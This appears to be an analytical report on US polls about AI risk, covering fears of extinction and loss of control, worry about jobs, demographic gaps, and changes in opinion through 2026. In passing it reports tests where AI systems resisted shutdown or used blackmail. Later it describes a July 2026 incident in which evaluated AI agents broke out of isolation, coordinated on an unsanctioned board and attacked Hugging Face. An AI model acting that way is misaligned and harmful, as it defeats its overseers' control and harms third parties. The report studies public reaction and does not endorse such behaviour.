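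Asking people whether an AI system has ever disabled a shutdown command in a test measures what they know, not how worried they are. A respondent might know that this has happened and regard it as a software bug, while another might believe it has never happened and still fear that it will. To measure concern about shutdown resistance, a pollster would have to ask how likely people think it is outside a laboratory and whether they think the operators could still stop the system.

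The closest poll results on legally requiring an off switch for AI concern broader policy aims. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it is extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Requiring an off switch would be one way to pursue that aim, but people who support the aim might still oppose the law if it made hospital software less reliable or allowed officials to cut off a service they depend on.

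A question about a mandatory off switch would also need to mention a drawback, because almost nobody objects to a safety feature that has none. Quinnipiac mentioned one when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. In the same sample, 25% were unconcerned about AI threatening human survival, so at least 11% of all respondents were unconcerned and still wanted the standards. High support for an off switch would likewise be poor evidence of how many people expect AI to resist one, because people can want a safeguard without expecting to need it.

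### How 73%, 27% and 6% can all be true

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Four months later, Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival. The 73% and 6% figures can both be correct because the first measures concern and the second measures priority, so quoting either alone could mislead.

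If both pollsters had questioned the same 100 people, and everyone who thought extinction likely was also concerned, 73 people would be concerned, but 46 of them would not call extinction likely. One of the 46 might be a teacher who puts the chance at 5%. That is far too low to count as likely, but most people would be concerned about a 5% chance that their house would burn down, let alone that everyone would die. The teacher could sincerely give both answers and, without contradiction, name the cost of living and health care as the top two issues, because those affect the family every week.

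According to figures from The Argument, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in the top two. The other 4% who ranked AI highly did not call extinction likely and must have had another concern, perhaps jobs or data centres. About 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These rates are rough because the figures are rounded. Even so, believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

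The poll does not establish the claim in The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care", because respondents could list only two issues and may care a great deal about a third. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, offers a better explanation, which is that the danger stays theoretical as long as people see no effect on their own lives. Voters may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Asking voters when they expect it and what they think governments can do would help to separate these explanations.

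The two polls were worded differently, and Quinnipiac questioned adults in general while The Argument questioned registered voters. The difference in population probably matters little. In YouGov's October 2025 survey, 61% of each group thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 64% of each thought it would probably match humans at any intellectual task.

Timing could matter more, since Quinnipiac's poll followed new warnings about rogue AI agents, and some people may have become concerned since The Argument's poll in early June. But rising concern cannot explain all the differences, because YouGov found 53% expecting AI to destroy humanity in October 2025, about twice The Argument's later figure for extinction. Some of that gap is probably because YouGov offered no "not sure" option and set no time limit. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "extinct", since it might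 include the ruin of civilisation with millions of people still alive.

### Who is more concerned

Supporters of the Democratic Party are only moderately more worried than supporters of the Republican Party. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. If each group made up about a third of the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points, so the difference is probably real. Yet Landymore reports that the 17% who were "almost certain" split evenly between the two groups. YouGov found a similar gap when it asked about technology in general, as 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

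Both questions were about human extinction or destruction, which is narrower than loss of control. A YouGov poll in October 2025 asked about a belief closer to control, and 64% of both Democrats and Republicans said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, as did 61% of both men and women. The partisan gap in fear therefore probably doesn't come from different expectations of what AI will be able to do.

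Women seem more insistent than men that control should come first. In the Bryson Gillette survey, women made up 55% of those who wanted superhuman AI either never or only after developers had shown that they could control it. If women were 51% of the whole sample, about 69% of women held this view, compared with 59% of men. Men made up 66% of those content with normal or rapid development, a position held by about 22% of men and 11% of women on the same assumption. The cautious group was also older than average, with 45% aged 55 or over, while 39% of the less cautious group were under 35. These are views about policy, and people who want rapid development may be just as convinced as the cautious group that AI could escape control.

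The widest gaps are between people who know more and less about AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how many of 16 current AI abilities they judged correctly. About a quarter scored high and 15% scored low.

| Share calling this a good reason | All | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not to build superhuman AI** | | | | |
| AI becomes impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
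| AI improves beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| AI replaces human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Humanity may go extinct | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| **To build superhuman AI** | | | | |
| It solves all major scientific challenges | 67% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| It creates abundance and ends scarcity | 66% | 71% | 67% | 54% |

The 25-point gap on control is far too wide to be due to chance, but two features of the survey make it weaker evidence that people become more worried as they learn more about AI. Low scorers were also less impressed by some of the benefits, so part of the gap may reflect a general reluctance to call anything a good reason. That reluctance cannot explain all of it, because the gaps on the benefits are smaller. The bigger problem is that the test gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act against being shut down, so people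 who already thought of AI as hard to control had a better chance of a high score.

Frequent users and self-described experts answered more like the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more willing to give technology companies a say. Thirty-nine percent of daily users supported unrestricted development, the same share as among low scorers. Frequent use may make AI seem harmless, or people who already trust AI may use it more. Neither explanation would show that daily users expect humans to keep control of AI, since some may accept the risk for the benefits.

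### A comparison with Germany

The polls above are all American, and their results may not hold elsewhere. Political leaders and the press discuss AI differently in other countries, where people may have more faith that regulators will control it. The German ratings that Brauner and colleagues published in 2024 allow a rough comparison, because they cover the same two outcomes as YouGov's American survey.

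YouGov's percentages must be converted to the German scale, which runs from −100 (very unlikely) to +100 (very likely), before the results can be compared. If "very likely" counts as +100, "somewhat likely" as +33, "not very likely" as −33 and "not likely at all" as −100, the American average for AI escaping human control is (25 × 100 + 38 × 33 − 27 × 33 − 10 × 100) / 100, or about +19, compared with +18 in Germany. For AI destroying humanity, the American average is about +7 and the German average is −20.

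Germans and Americans seem about equally inclined to expect loss of control, but Americans are more inclined to expect it to end in destruction. However, the Germans were judging only the next ten years, while the Americans had no time limit. The limit should have lowered both German figures, so Germans might well have rated loss of control as more likely than Americans did if both had answered the same question. It could also explain much of the difference on destruction, since a system might escape control within ten years but take much longer to cause destruction.

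## Concern about jobs compared with concern about control

Americans worry about losing jobs to AI at least as much as they worry about losing control of it. The two dangers get similar ratings when pollsters ask people to rate each one separately, but job loss tends to rank higher when people have to choose between the two or pick their worries from a long list.

### Rating each danger separately

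About 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported on 8 October 2026. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. The poll surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

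Only about half of people called promoting innovation important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, so they were not calling everything important. But the question was about the government's priorities, which can differ from people's own fears.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found similar levels of concern about jobs and loss of control. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. They put concern about loss of control at around 60%, but that figure summarises several polls, so the three-point difference means little.

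*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns one at a time, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), after reading an explanation of each. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. The elimination of jobs came fourth, ceding more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence, meaning AI that drastically surpasses people at everything, thirteenth. The explanation of superintelligence described a severe loss of control, in which a system would prevent anyone from stopping it and might end all life on earth. Apart from the top three and the suffering of AI systems, which came last, the average ratings were close together. With so few participants, chance could easily change the order of neighbouring concerns.

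### Choosing between the two

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation on 27 July 2026, reports that voters leaned towards the economy when asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. The article gives no percentages, so the lead may be slight or large. "Disruption in the economy" also covers more than jobs, and some voters may have been thinking of prices or their savings.

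Poll respondents can seem equally concerned about jobs and control when they rate each separately, but favor one when they have to choose. A rating question counts everyone whose worry exceeds some level, while a forced choice counts everyone who worries more about one than the other, even slightly. Suppose 100 voters worry about jobs and control as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10, and those above 6 tell a pollster they are concerned.

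| Number of voters | Worry about jobs | Worry about control |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 8 |
| 30 | 7 | 8 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 |

When voters rate the two issues separately, 80 are concerned about jobs and 80 about control. Forced to choose one, the same voters pick jobs by 70 to 30. Their average worry is 7.4 for jobs and 7.0 for control, so there is a real difference that the separate ratings don't show and the forced choice greatly exaggerates.

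Trippenbach and colleagues criticise rating scales for "top-box inflation", the tendency of respondents to give many items the highest marks. They therefore tested campaign messages with repeated forced choices, and the messages about jobs did best.

The AP-NORC result may differ from the think tank's partly because the polls asked about different things, as well as in different formats. AP-NORC asked what the government should do, and the think tank asked what worried people. A voter who fears a recession more than runaway AI could still think that only the government can prevent runaway AI. To isolate the effect of the format, a pollster would have to ask a random half of a sample to rate two items and the other half to choose between the same two.

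The result of a forced choice also depends on the alternatives. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% were most concerned about job loss as AI improves, compared with 29% for higher electricity costs and 24% for blackouts. So even if more people choose job loss over loss of control in a two-way question, job loss is not necessarily the public's main worry about AI.

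### Picking worries from a long list

The widest gap comes from a survey by Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov showed 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over a list of 20 possible harms from AI. Respondents flagged those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried, followed by cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for oneself (56%), and misinformation (52%). A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

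A gap of 37 points is too large to be due to chance in a sample this size, but the wording of the items can explain some of it. The item about rogue AI combined loss of control with the end of civilisation, so a respondent who feared that a runaway system would black out a few cities had reason to skip it. The item about job loss set no minimum scale, so a respondent who expected a few thousand lay-offs could count as worried.

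A week before Anthropic's survey began, 53% of respondents in YouGov's poll for Yahoo said AI was likely to destroy humanity at some point. In Anthropic's survey, about half that share selected a similar outcome as a worry from a list of 20. Some people may think the event is likely but too distant to worry about. Others may have called it likely only because YouGov asked them about it directly.

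Anthropic's respondents could also skip items, while participants in Travis M.'s study had to rate every concern after reading about it. Asking people to flag their concerns on a long list probably works partly like a forced choice, since most will flag only what comes to mind first. This may be why the two surveys' results differ so much, although both asked about jobs and control separately.

How highly people rank loss of control also seems to depend on how extreme the scenario is. In Travis M.'s study, gradually ceding control ranked above superintelligence. A 2024 Australian survey included an even milder item. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* lists job loss, AI-enabled cyber attacks and AI systems "being misused or accidentally acting in ways that harm people" among the risks that concerned Australians most. Because the last item includes misuse, it can't show how many people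 feared AI acting on its own, but it does suggest that a harmful accident worries people more readily than the end of civilisation does.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

In each of four American polls from 2026, most respondents expected AI to cause job losses. The polls were conducted by Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), Pew Research Center (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

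| Pollster | What respondents judged | Expected fewer jobs or a negative effect | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Number of US jobs over ten years | 79% | 73% in 2025 |
| Pew Research Center | US jobs over 20 years | 71% | 64% in August 2024 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll (March) | Number of job opportunities for people | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (June–July) | Effect on employment and jobs over ten years | 58% | None |

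Differences in the answer options explain some of the spread. Pew offered "not sure", which 14% chose. Annenberg offered the option that good and bad effects would be equal, which 23% chose. Annenberg's lower figure does not mean that its respondents were optimistic about jobs, since only 12% expected a positive effect.

Expectations of job losses have risen in all three polls that have an earlier result. Quinnipiac's figure rose 14 points in eleven months, far more than chance would produce. Part of Gallup's rise reversed an earlier dip from 75%, its figure before 2025.

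These forecasts don't measure worry. But in June 2026, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 70% of registered voters were concerned about AI taking jobs, so most people who expect job losses probably worry about them.

### The country's jobs and one's own

People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, more than 70% of both white-collar and blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. Another 48% were not concerned at all.

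More people express concern about AI's effect on jobs when the question is broader. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed Americans surveyed in February and March 2026 said they were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, reports that 56% of respondents were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year, and 79% were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer job opportunities.

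Blue Rose Research's figures also show that mentioning AI can inflate reported concern. Of the same respondents, 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason, while 56% were concerned about losing one because of AI. If people answered consistently, the first figure would be at least as high as the second, because "any reason" includes AI. Mentioning AI probably made some respondents think of a threat they would not otherwise have considered.

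People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs nationally, probably in part because they are optimistic about themselves. But if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would be right to expect that the country would have fewer jobs and that they would keep their own. Many people who foresee job losses over 20 years will also have retired by then.

### Who worries about jobs

Polls differ on whether younger or older adults are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964). Annenberg also found young adults more pessimistic: 69% of people under 30 expected a negative effect on employment, compared with 50% of those aged 65 or over. But in Gallup's survey, 75% of people under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with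 84% of those aged 45 to 59. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults in May, also found younger people less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs.

The questions' wording may explain the difference. Gallup and CBS News asked about the number of jobs in the country, while Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities for people". A graduate who is struggling to find work may think there are plenty of jobs but few openings. The share of Gallup's young respondents who expect fewer jobs is also catching up, from only 62% in 2025.

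Young workers are less worried than middle-aged workers about losing their own work to AI. Among working people in Annenberg's spring results, about 33% of those under 30 were worried, compared with about 48% of those aged 30 to 49 and 40% of those aged 50 to 64. People in their thirties and forties are more likely to have a mortgage, children and a career that would be hard to restart.

Surveys also conflict on how education relates to concern about job loss. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to worry about it than people who had not gone beyond high school. The Center Square found greater concern among less educated voters, about 40% of whom were "very concerned". Anthropic counted anyone who was even somewhat worried, so mild worry may be more common among graduates and strong worry more common among everyone else. Quinnipiac found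 that white-collar and blue-collar workers had almost the same expectations for the country.

Income is more consistently linked to concern about jobs. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56% of people with household incomes below $50,000 worried about AI displacing jobs, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 49% of the lower-wage workers surveyed thought they could lose their own jobs to AI, and 70% would stop the development of AI that could eliminate many jobs.

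Democrats and Republicans differ more in worry about their own jobs than in worry about job loss in general. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job loss. In Annenberg's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about their own jobs or hours.

People who use AI every day at work were less worried about job loss than people who don't use it at all (54% and 70% in Anthropic's survey). But in Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users and non-users were about equally likely to expect a negative effect on employment (57% and 58%), though non-users were more likely to call the effect very negative. Regular users may expect the same losses but consider them less serious, or feel safer themselves.

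### Why jobs might come first

Job loss has at least three features that could explain why it sometimes outranks loss of control as a concern: it is more personal, nearer in time, and easier to picture. No survey has varied these features one at a time, but the results so far fit some of the explanations better than others.

People worry more about other people's jobs than about their own, which suggests that personal danger is not the main source of the concern. In Travis M.'s study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Half of Annenberg's respondents aged 65 or over expected AI to harm employment, although about three-quarters of that age group were not working. Only 30% of workers in Quinnipiac's poll feared for their own jobs, which is close to the 27% in Anthropic's survey who worried about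 rogue AI. The higher figures among poorer people suggest that personal exposure also contributes to the concern. Personal exposure may also need to include risks to family, because a grandmother with a secure pension can worry about whether her grandson will find work.

Timing has more support, although people do not think mass job loss is imminent. Gallup and Pew found that large majorities expect job losses over ten and 20 years, and Blue Rose Research concluded from its figures that voters don't see an immediate threat. But ten-year forecasts that Brauner and colleagues collected in Germany suggest that people probably expect to lose jobs sooner than control.

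A poll by The Argument also suggests that people react to changes that have already happened. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, with the exceptions of software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This could reflect timing, but it could also reflect ease of imagination, since people can most easily picture changes they have already seen.

Anthropic points out that the most common worries in its survey all have precedents. Machines replaced workers, smartphones made people dependent and social media spread misinformation long before today's AI. People can widely fear a danger they have not yet experienced, provided they know what it would look like. For example, of those who worried about cognitive dependency, only about a fifth said they would be significantly disrupted if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did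 not worry.

Films complicate this explanation, because they have made rogue AI easy to picture too. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, described both "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on a motorway near his home and *The Terminator*, but his main concern was losing his job. People may worry more about dangers they can picture as part of ordinary life. That would also explain why ceding everyday decisions ranked above superintelligence in Travis M.'s study, if the difference is not due to chance.

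A simpler possibility is that people think job loss is more likely. Eom and colleagues found that many Americans believe generative AI only follows human instructions. People who believe this still have good reason to fear for their jobs, because an employer could instruct AI to do work such as accounting.

### Whether the same people hold both worries

The published results of these surveys include no crosstab or correlation between concern about jobs and concern about control, so the totals only set limits on how far the two groups overlap. If 80% of the AP-NORC sample called human control highly important and 80% said the same of protecting workers, at least 60% must have said both and therefore want the government to treat both as priorities.

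The limits on the overlap are much looser in Anthropic's survey, where 64% worried about job loss and about 27% about rogue AI. Between 0% and 27% of the sample could hold both worries, and at least 37% must worry about jobs but not rogue AI. If the two worries were unrelated, about 17% would hold both (0.64 × 0.27). A share well above that would mean the worries tend to go together.

Indirect evidence suggests that concern about jobs and concern about control are related. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on Anthropic's list, so a general attitude to AI probably affects both concerns. But the two may not have exactly the same sources. In Travis M.'s study, people who described themselves as more spiritual were somewhat more concerned about superintelligence (a correlation of 0.20), while no demographic trait had a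 comparable link with concern about jobs.

Distrust may also connect the two concerns. In CBS News's May poll, people who doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the detailed results, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace workers, and 78% thought the companies wanted more power for themselves (CBS News, 2026). Some people who worry about who controls AI may therefore fear the companies' power rather than AI escaping their control.

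## How public concern has changed over time and after the events of 2026

Americans have grown more negative about AI since 2022, though the change came in bursts. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that opinion data comparable over many years is rare because most surveys capture a single moment. Most of the evidence also concerns AI in general. Pollsters have seldom repeated a question about extinction, and none of the main survey series includes a question about whether people will lose control of AI.

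Polls can measure change in public concern only if they ask the same question, in the same words, of the same kind of sample. In March 2026, 80% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI, and in September 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The September question was about a much narrower fear, so the two figures do not show that concern fell by seven points. For the same reason, the 41% who told YouGov that they feared "a technology" would end the human race do not belong in a series about AI.

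### General unease since 2022

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives all the results so far.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
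| November 2021 (different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose from 38% in December 2022, when the question was first asked in its current wording, to 52% in 2026. The 2021 figure of 37% is not directly comparable, because respondents that year were first told that AI programs learn tasks that humans typically do, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

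Nearly all of the rise came in the following eight months. Pew asked the question in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and again about two months after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Between the two surveys, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and the press reported warnings of extinction, so the series can't show which of these raised concern.

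The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Concern may have kept growing, though, because someone who went from mildly uneasy to terrified would give the same answer both times.

In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The increase is far larger than chance would produce in samples of 1,562 and 1,397. Most of the net increase came from a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%.

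Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The rise between 2025 and 2026 therefore returned the share to about its 2023 level. Among people under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. If they make up about a fifth of adults, the share among people 30 and over must have fallen from about 42% to about 37% over the same period.

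Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's mainly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, an option 52% chose in 2026. The levels are not comparable, but both series rose between 2025 and 2026.

Anger about AI has also grown. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey run three times since October 2024. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the anger. The survey used opt-in samples throughout, but a constant bias would distort the level of anger more than the change in it.

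*Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast. The shares who expect AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on school education over the next 20 years rose sharply, and young adults drove both increases. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, with a margin of error of 1.5 points (Park, 2026, *Methodology*). *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) adds that people are especially wary of AI's effect on news and human relationships.

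Pew also asked people how much control they have over AI in their own lives, which is easy to confuse with loss-of-control risk. A customer who can't get past a bank's chatbot to a human may feel they have no control over AI without expecting the bank to lose control of it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,136 adults between 2 and 7 December 2026, 52% agreed that AI is bad for humanity and 31% disagreed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *民调显示46%美国人对黄仁勋持负面看法，逾半数认为AI有害* (2026). In August 2025, 47% had agreed. The December poll's margin of error is about 2 points, so the rise is probably real if the earlier sample was of similar size. People who think AI makes us lazy or lonely could also agree that it is bad for humanity, so the result doesn't necessarily reflect concern about existential risk.

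### The one repeated question about extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race". Of the available survey series, this one comes closest to measuring concern about loss of control, although it also counts people who fear misuse.

In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that only 36% of 1,110 adults gave those answers between 27 November and 3 December 2024. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The first figure may have been unusually high because the question came last in a three-question poll, and the first two could have made people anxious. Some of the early alarm about chatbots may also have faded as people got used to them.

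Concern then began to rise again. In mid-2025, YouGov found that a larger share of Americans feared AI would end the human race than had in March of that year. The first widely reported tests in which AI systems resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail took place during those months, though few Americans seem to have known about them.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise would by itself add almost five points to the national figure, though changes among moderates could have added to that or offset it.

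Concern among liberals rose between 2023 and 2026, but most of the increase probably came after 2024, because national concern fell by ten points before it recovered.

### What happened between July and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It gave people who had known rogue AI mainly from films a real example.

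On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

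The public could learn different things from these events. The break-in showed AI systems acting outside the limits their developers had set. The letter and the September calls showed that people inside the industry were worried. That might persuade someone who had dismissed the danger as science fiction, or it might sound like marketing.

### Which polls can serve as before-and-after comparisons

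A useful comparison needs one poll shortly before an event and another soon after it, but most of the repeated questions were not asked at both times. The Annenberg Public Policy Center figures are the shares of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years.

| Series | Readings | Usable for July–September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (19–23 March 2026), 53% (released 30 September 2026) | Yes, for all three events together |
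| Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) | For the September calls only |
| Reuters/Ipsos: bad for humanity | 47% (August 2025), 52% (2–7 December 2026) | Barely: 16 months apart |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | As a "before" reading only |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative effect on the country | 42% (17 February–20 March 2026), 39% (16 June–19 July 2026) | No: ended before the letter |
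| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024), 30% (5 July–1 August 2026) | No: fieldwork ran through the July events |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | No: readings a year apart |
| YouGov: end of the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (November–December 2024), then 2026 | No: readings too far apart |

Quinnipiac's two polls provide the clearest comparison, and they show no increase in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm their daily lives. The share fell by two points, which could easily be due to chance. The break-in, the letter and the September calls did not produce a large, lasting rise in this share, unless something else lowered it at the same time.

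However, the question may not measure fear about loss of control well. A nurse who uses AI to write up notes could start to worry about rogue agents after reading about the break-in and still think that AI makes day-to-day work easier. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been a better measure, but there is no earlier result from the same wording to compare it with.

Concern did rise in September on the Reuters/Ipsos question about society. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that 39% saw a negative effect, the highest share since the pollster first asked in March. The increase since August was only three points, which chance alone could easily produce with 1,000 people in each poll, but probably not with 4,000. The August poll also came after the break-in and the letter, so comparing it with September's can't show whether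 either event changed opinion.

In the same September poll, 55% thought that slowing down AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. There is no earlier reading to compare these figures with, so it is unclear whether the company leaders changed anyone's mind or repeated what most people already thought.

Headlines about rising concern tend not to show when the rise began. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* opens by referring to a week of warnings about AI. If worry did rise in both countries, it might have been rising before the warnings, so the order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused it.

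The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey ended too early to measure a reaction to the letter, but it provides an unusually good baseline because the Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in late winter and in summer. Any change between the two therefore cannot be due to different people joining the sample. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from −7.2 to +2.4 percentage points, so the true change could have been a fall, a small rise or nothing. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI also barely changed, going from 78% to 76%.

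Individual answers changed more than the overall result. The correlation between a person's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same relative position. Within a few months, some people became more pessimistic and others less so, and these changes largely cancelled out. Small rises and falls between polls are therefore expected even without a dramatic event.

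### Why a rise after an event does not prove that the event caused it

Concern may already have been rising before the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, or about one point a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 61% by September 2026 even without a break-in, and an analyst who ignored the trend would have attributed the six-point rise since March to the summer's events. The actual figure was 53%, eight points below that projection. This gap is weak evidence that the events reassured people, because two earlier readings are too few to establish a trend and concern may have stopped rising in the spring.

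Other events can also affect public opinion. The December Reuters/Ipsos poll followed the break-in, the letter and the calls, but it also followed failures in November that disrupted American transport and banking. About 58% of respondents thought AI had probably played a part in recent outages that crippled email and flights, 凤凰网科技 reports. Many cybersecurity experts agreed, tracing the outages to organisations' efforts to patch software flaws that AI had helped to find. Someone stranded at an airport might well decide that AI is bad for humanity without having heard of Hugging Face.

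The two readings were taken 16 months apart, so they don't show when the five-point increase happened. All of it could have come by June 2026 or in the last week of November.

Opinion has also moved most on topics that have little to do with rogue agents. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by almost 12 points between late winter and summer, while expectations for the country hardly changed. In Pew's October survey, the sharp rises were in concern about the environment and schools. If the break-in had been the main cause of growing unease, worry about AI acting against its instructions should have risen more than worry about its effect on the environment. The increased worry that AI is moving too fast fits the summer's events better, but concern about jobs could also explain it.

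Political loyalty is another possible explanation. In August 2025, 49% of both Democrats and Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for humanity. By December 2026, 60% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said so. Assuming that Democrats, Republicans and everyone else each make up about a third of adults, the share among everyone else rose from about 43% to about 49%. Republicans were the only group whose share did not rise, although they had lived through the same events.

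The Greek news site Newpost's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) links the partisan gap to the Trump administration's promotion of AI, and adds that Democrats worry more than Republicans about machines wiping out humanity. Rutgers' figures fit that explanation. In late 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In summer 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while the national figure stayed at 46%. Much of this reversal must have happened before the break-in became widely known, because the fieldwork began on 5 July.

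Party loyalty can also affect how people interpret an event. A Democrat who distrusts the government's handling of AI may see the break-in as proof that nobody is in charge, while a Republican may see it as a contained technical failure. An event could therefore frighten one group considerably but barely change the national average level of concern.

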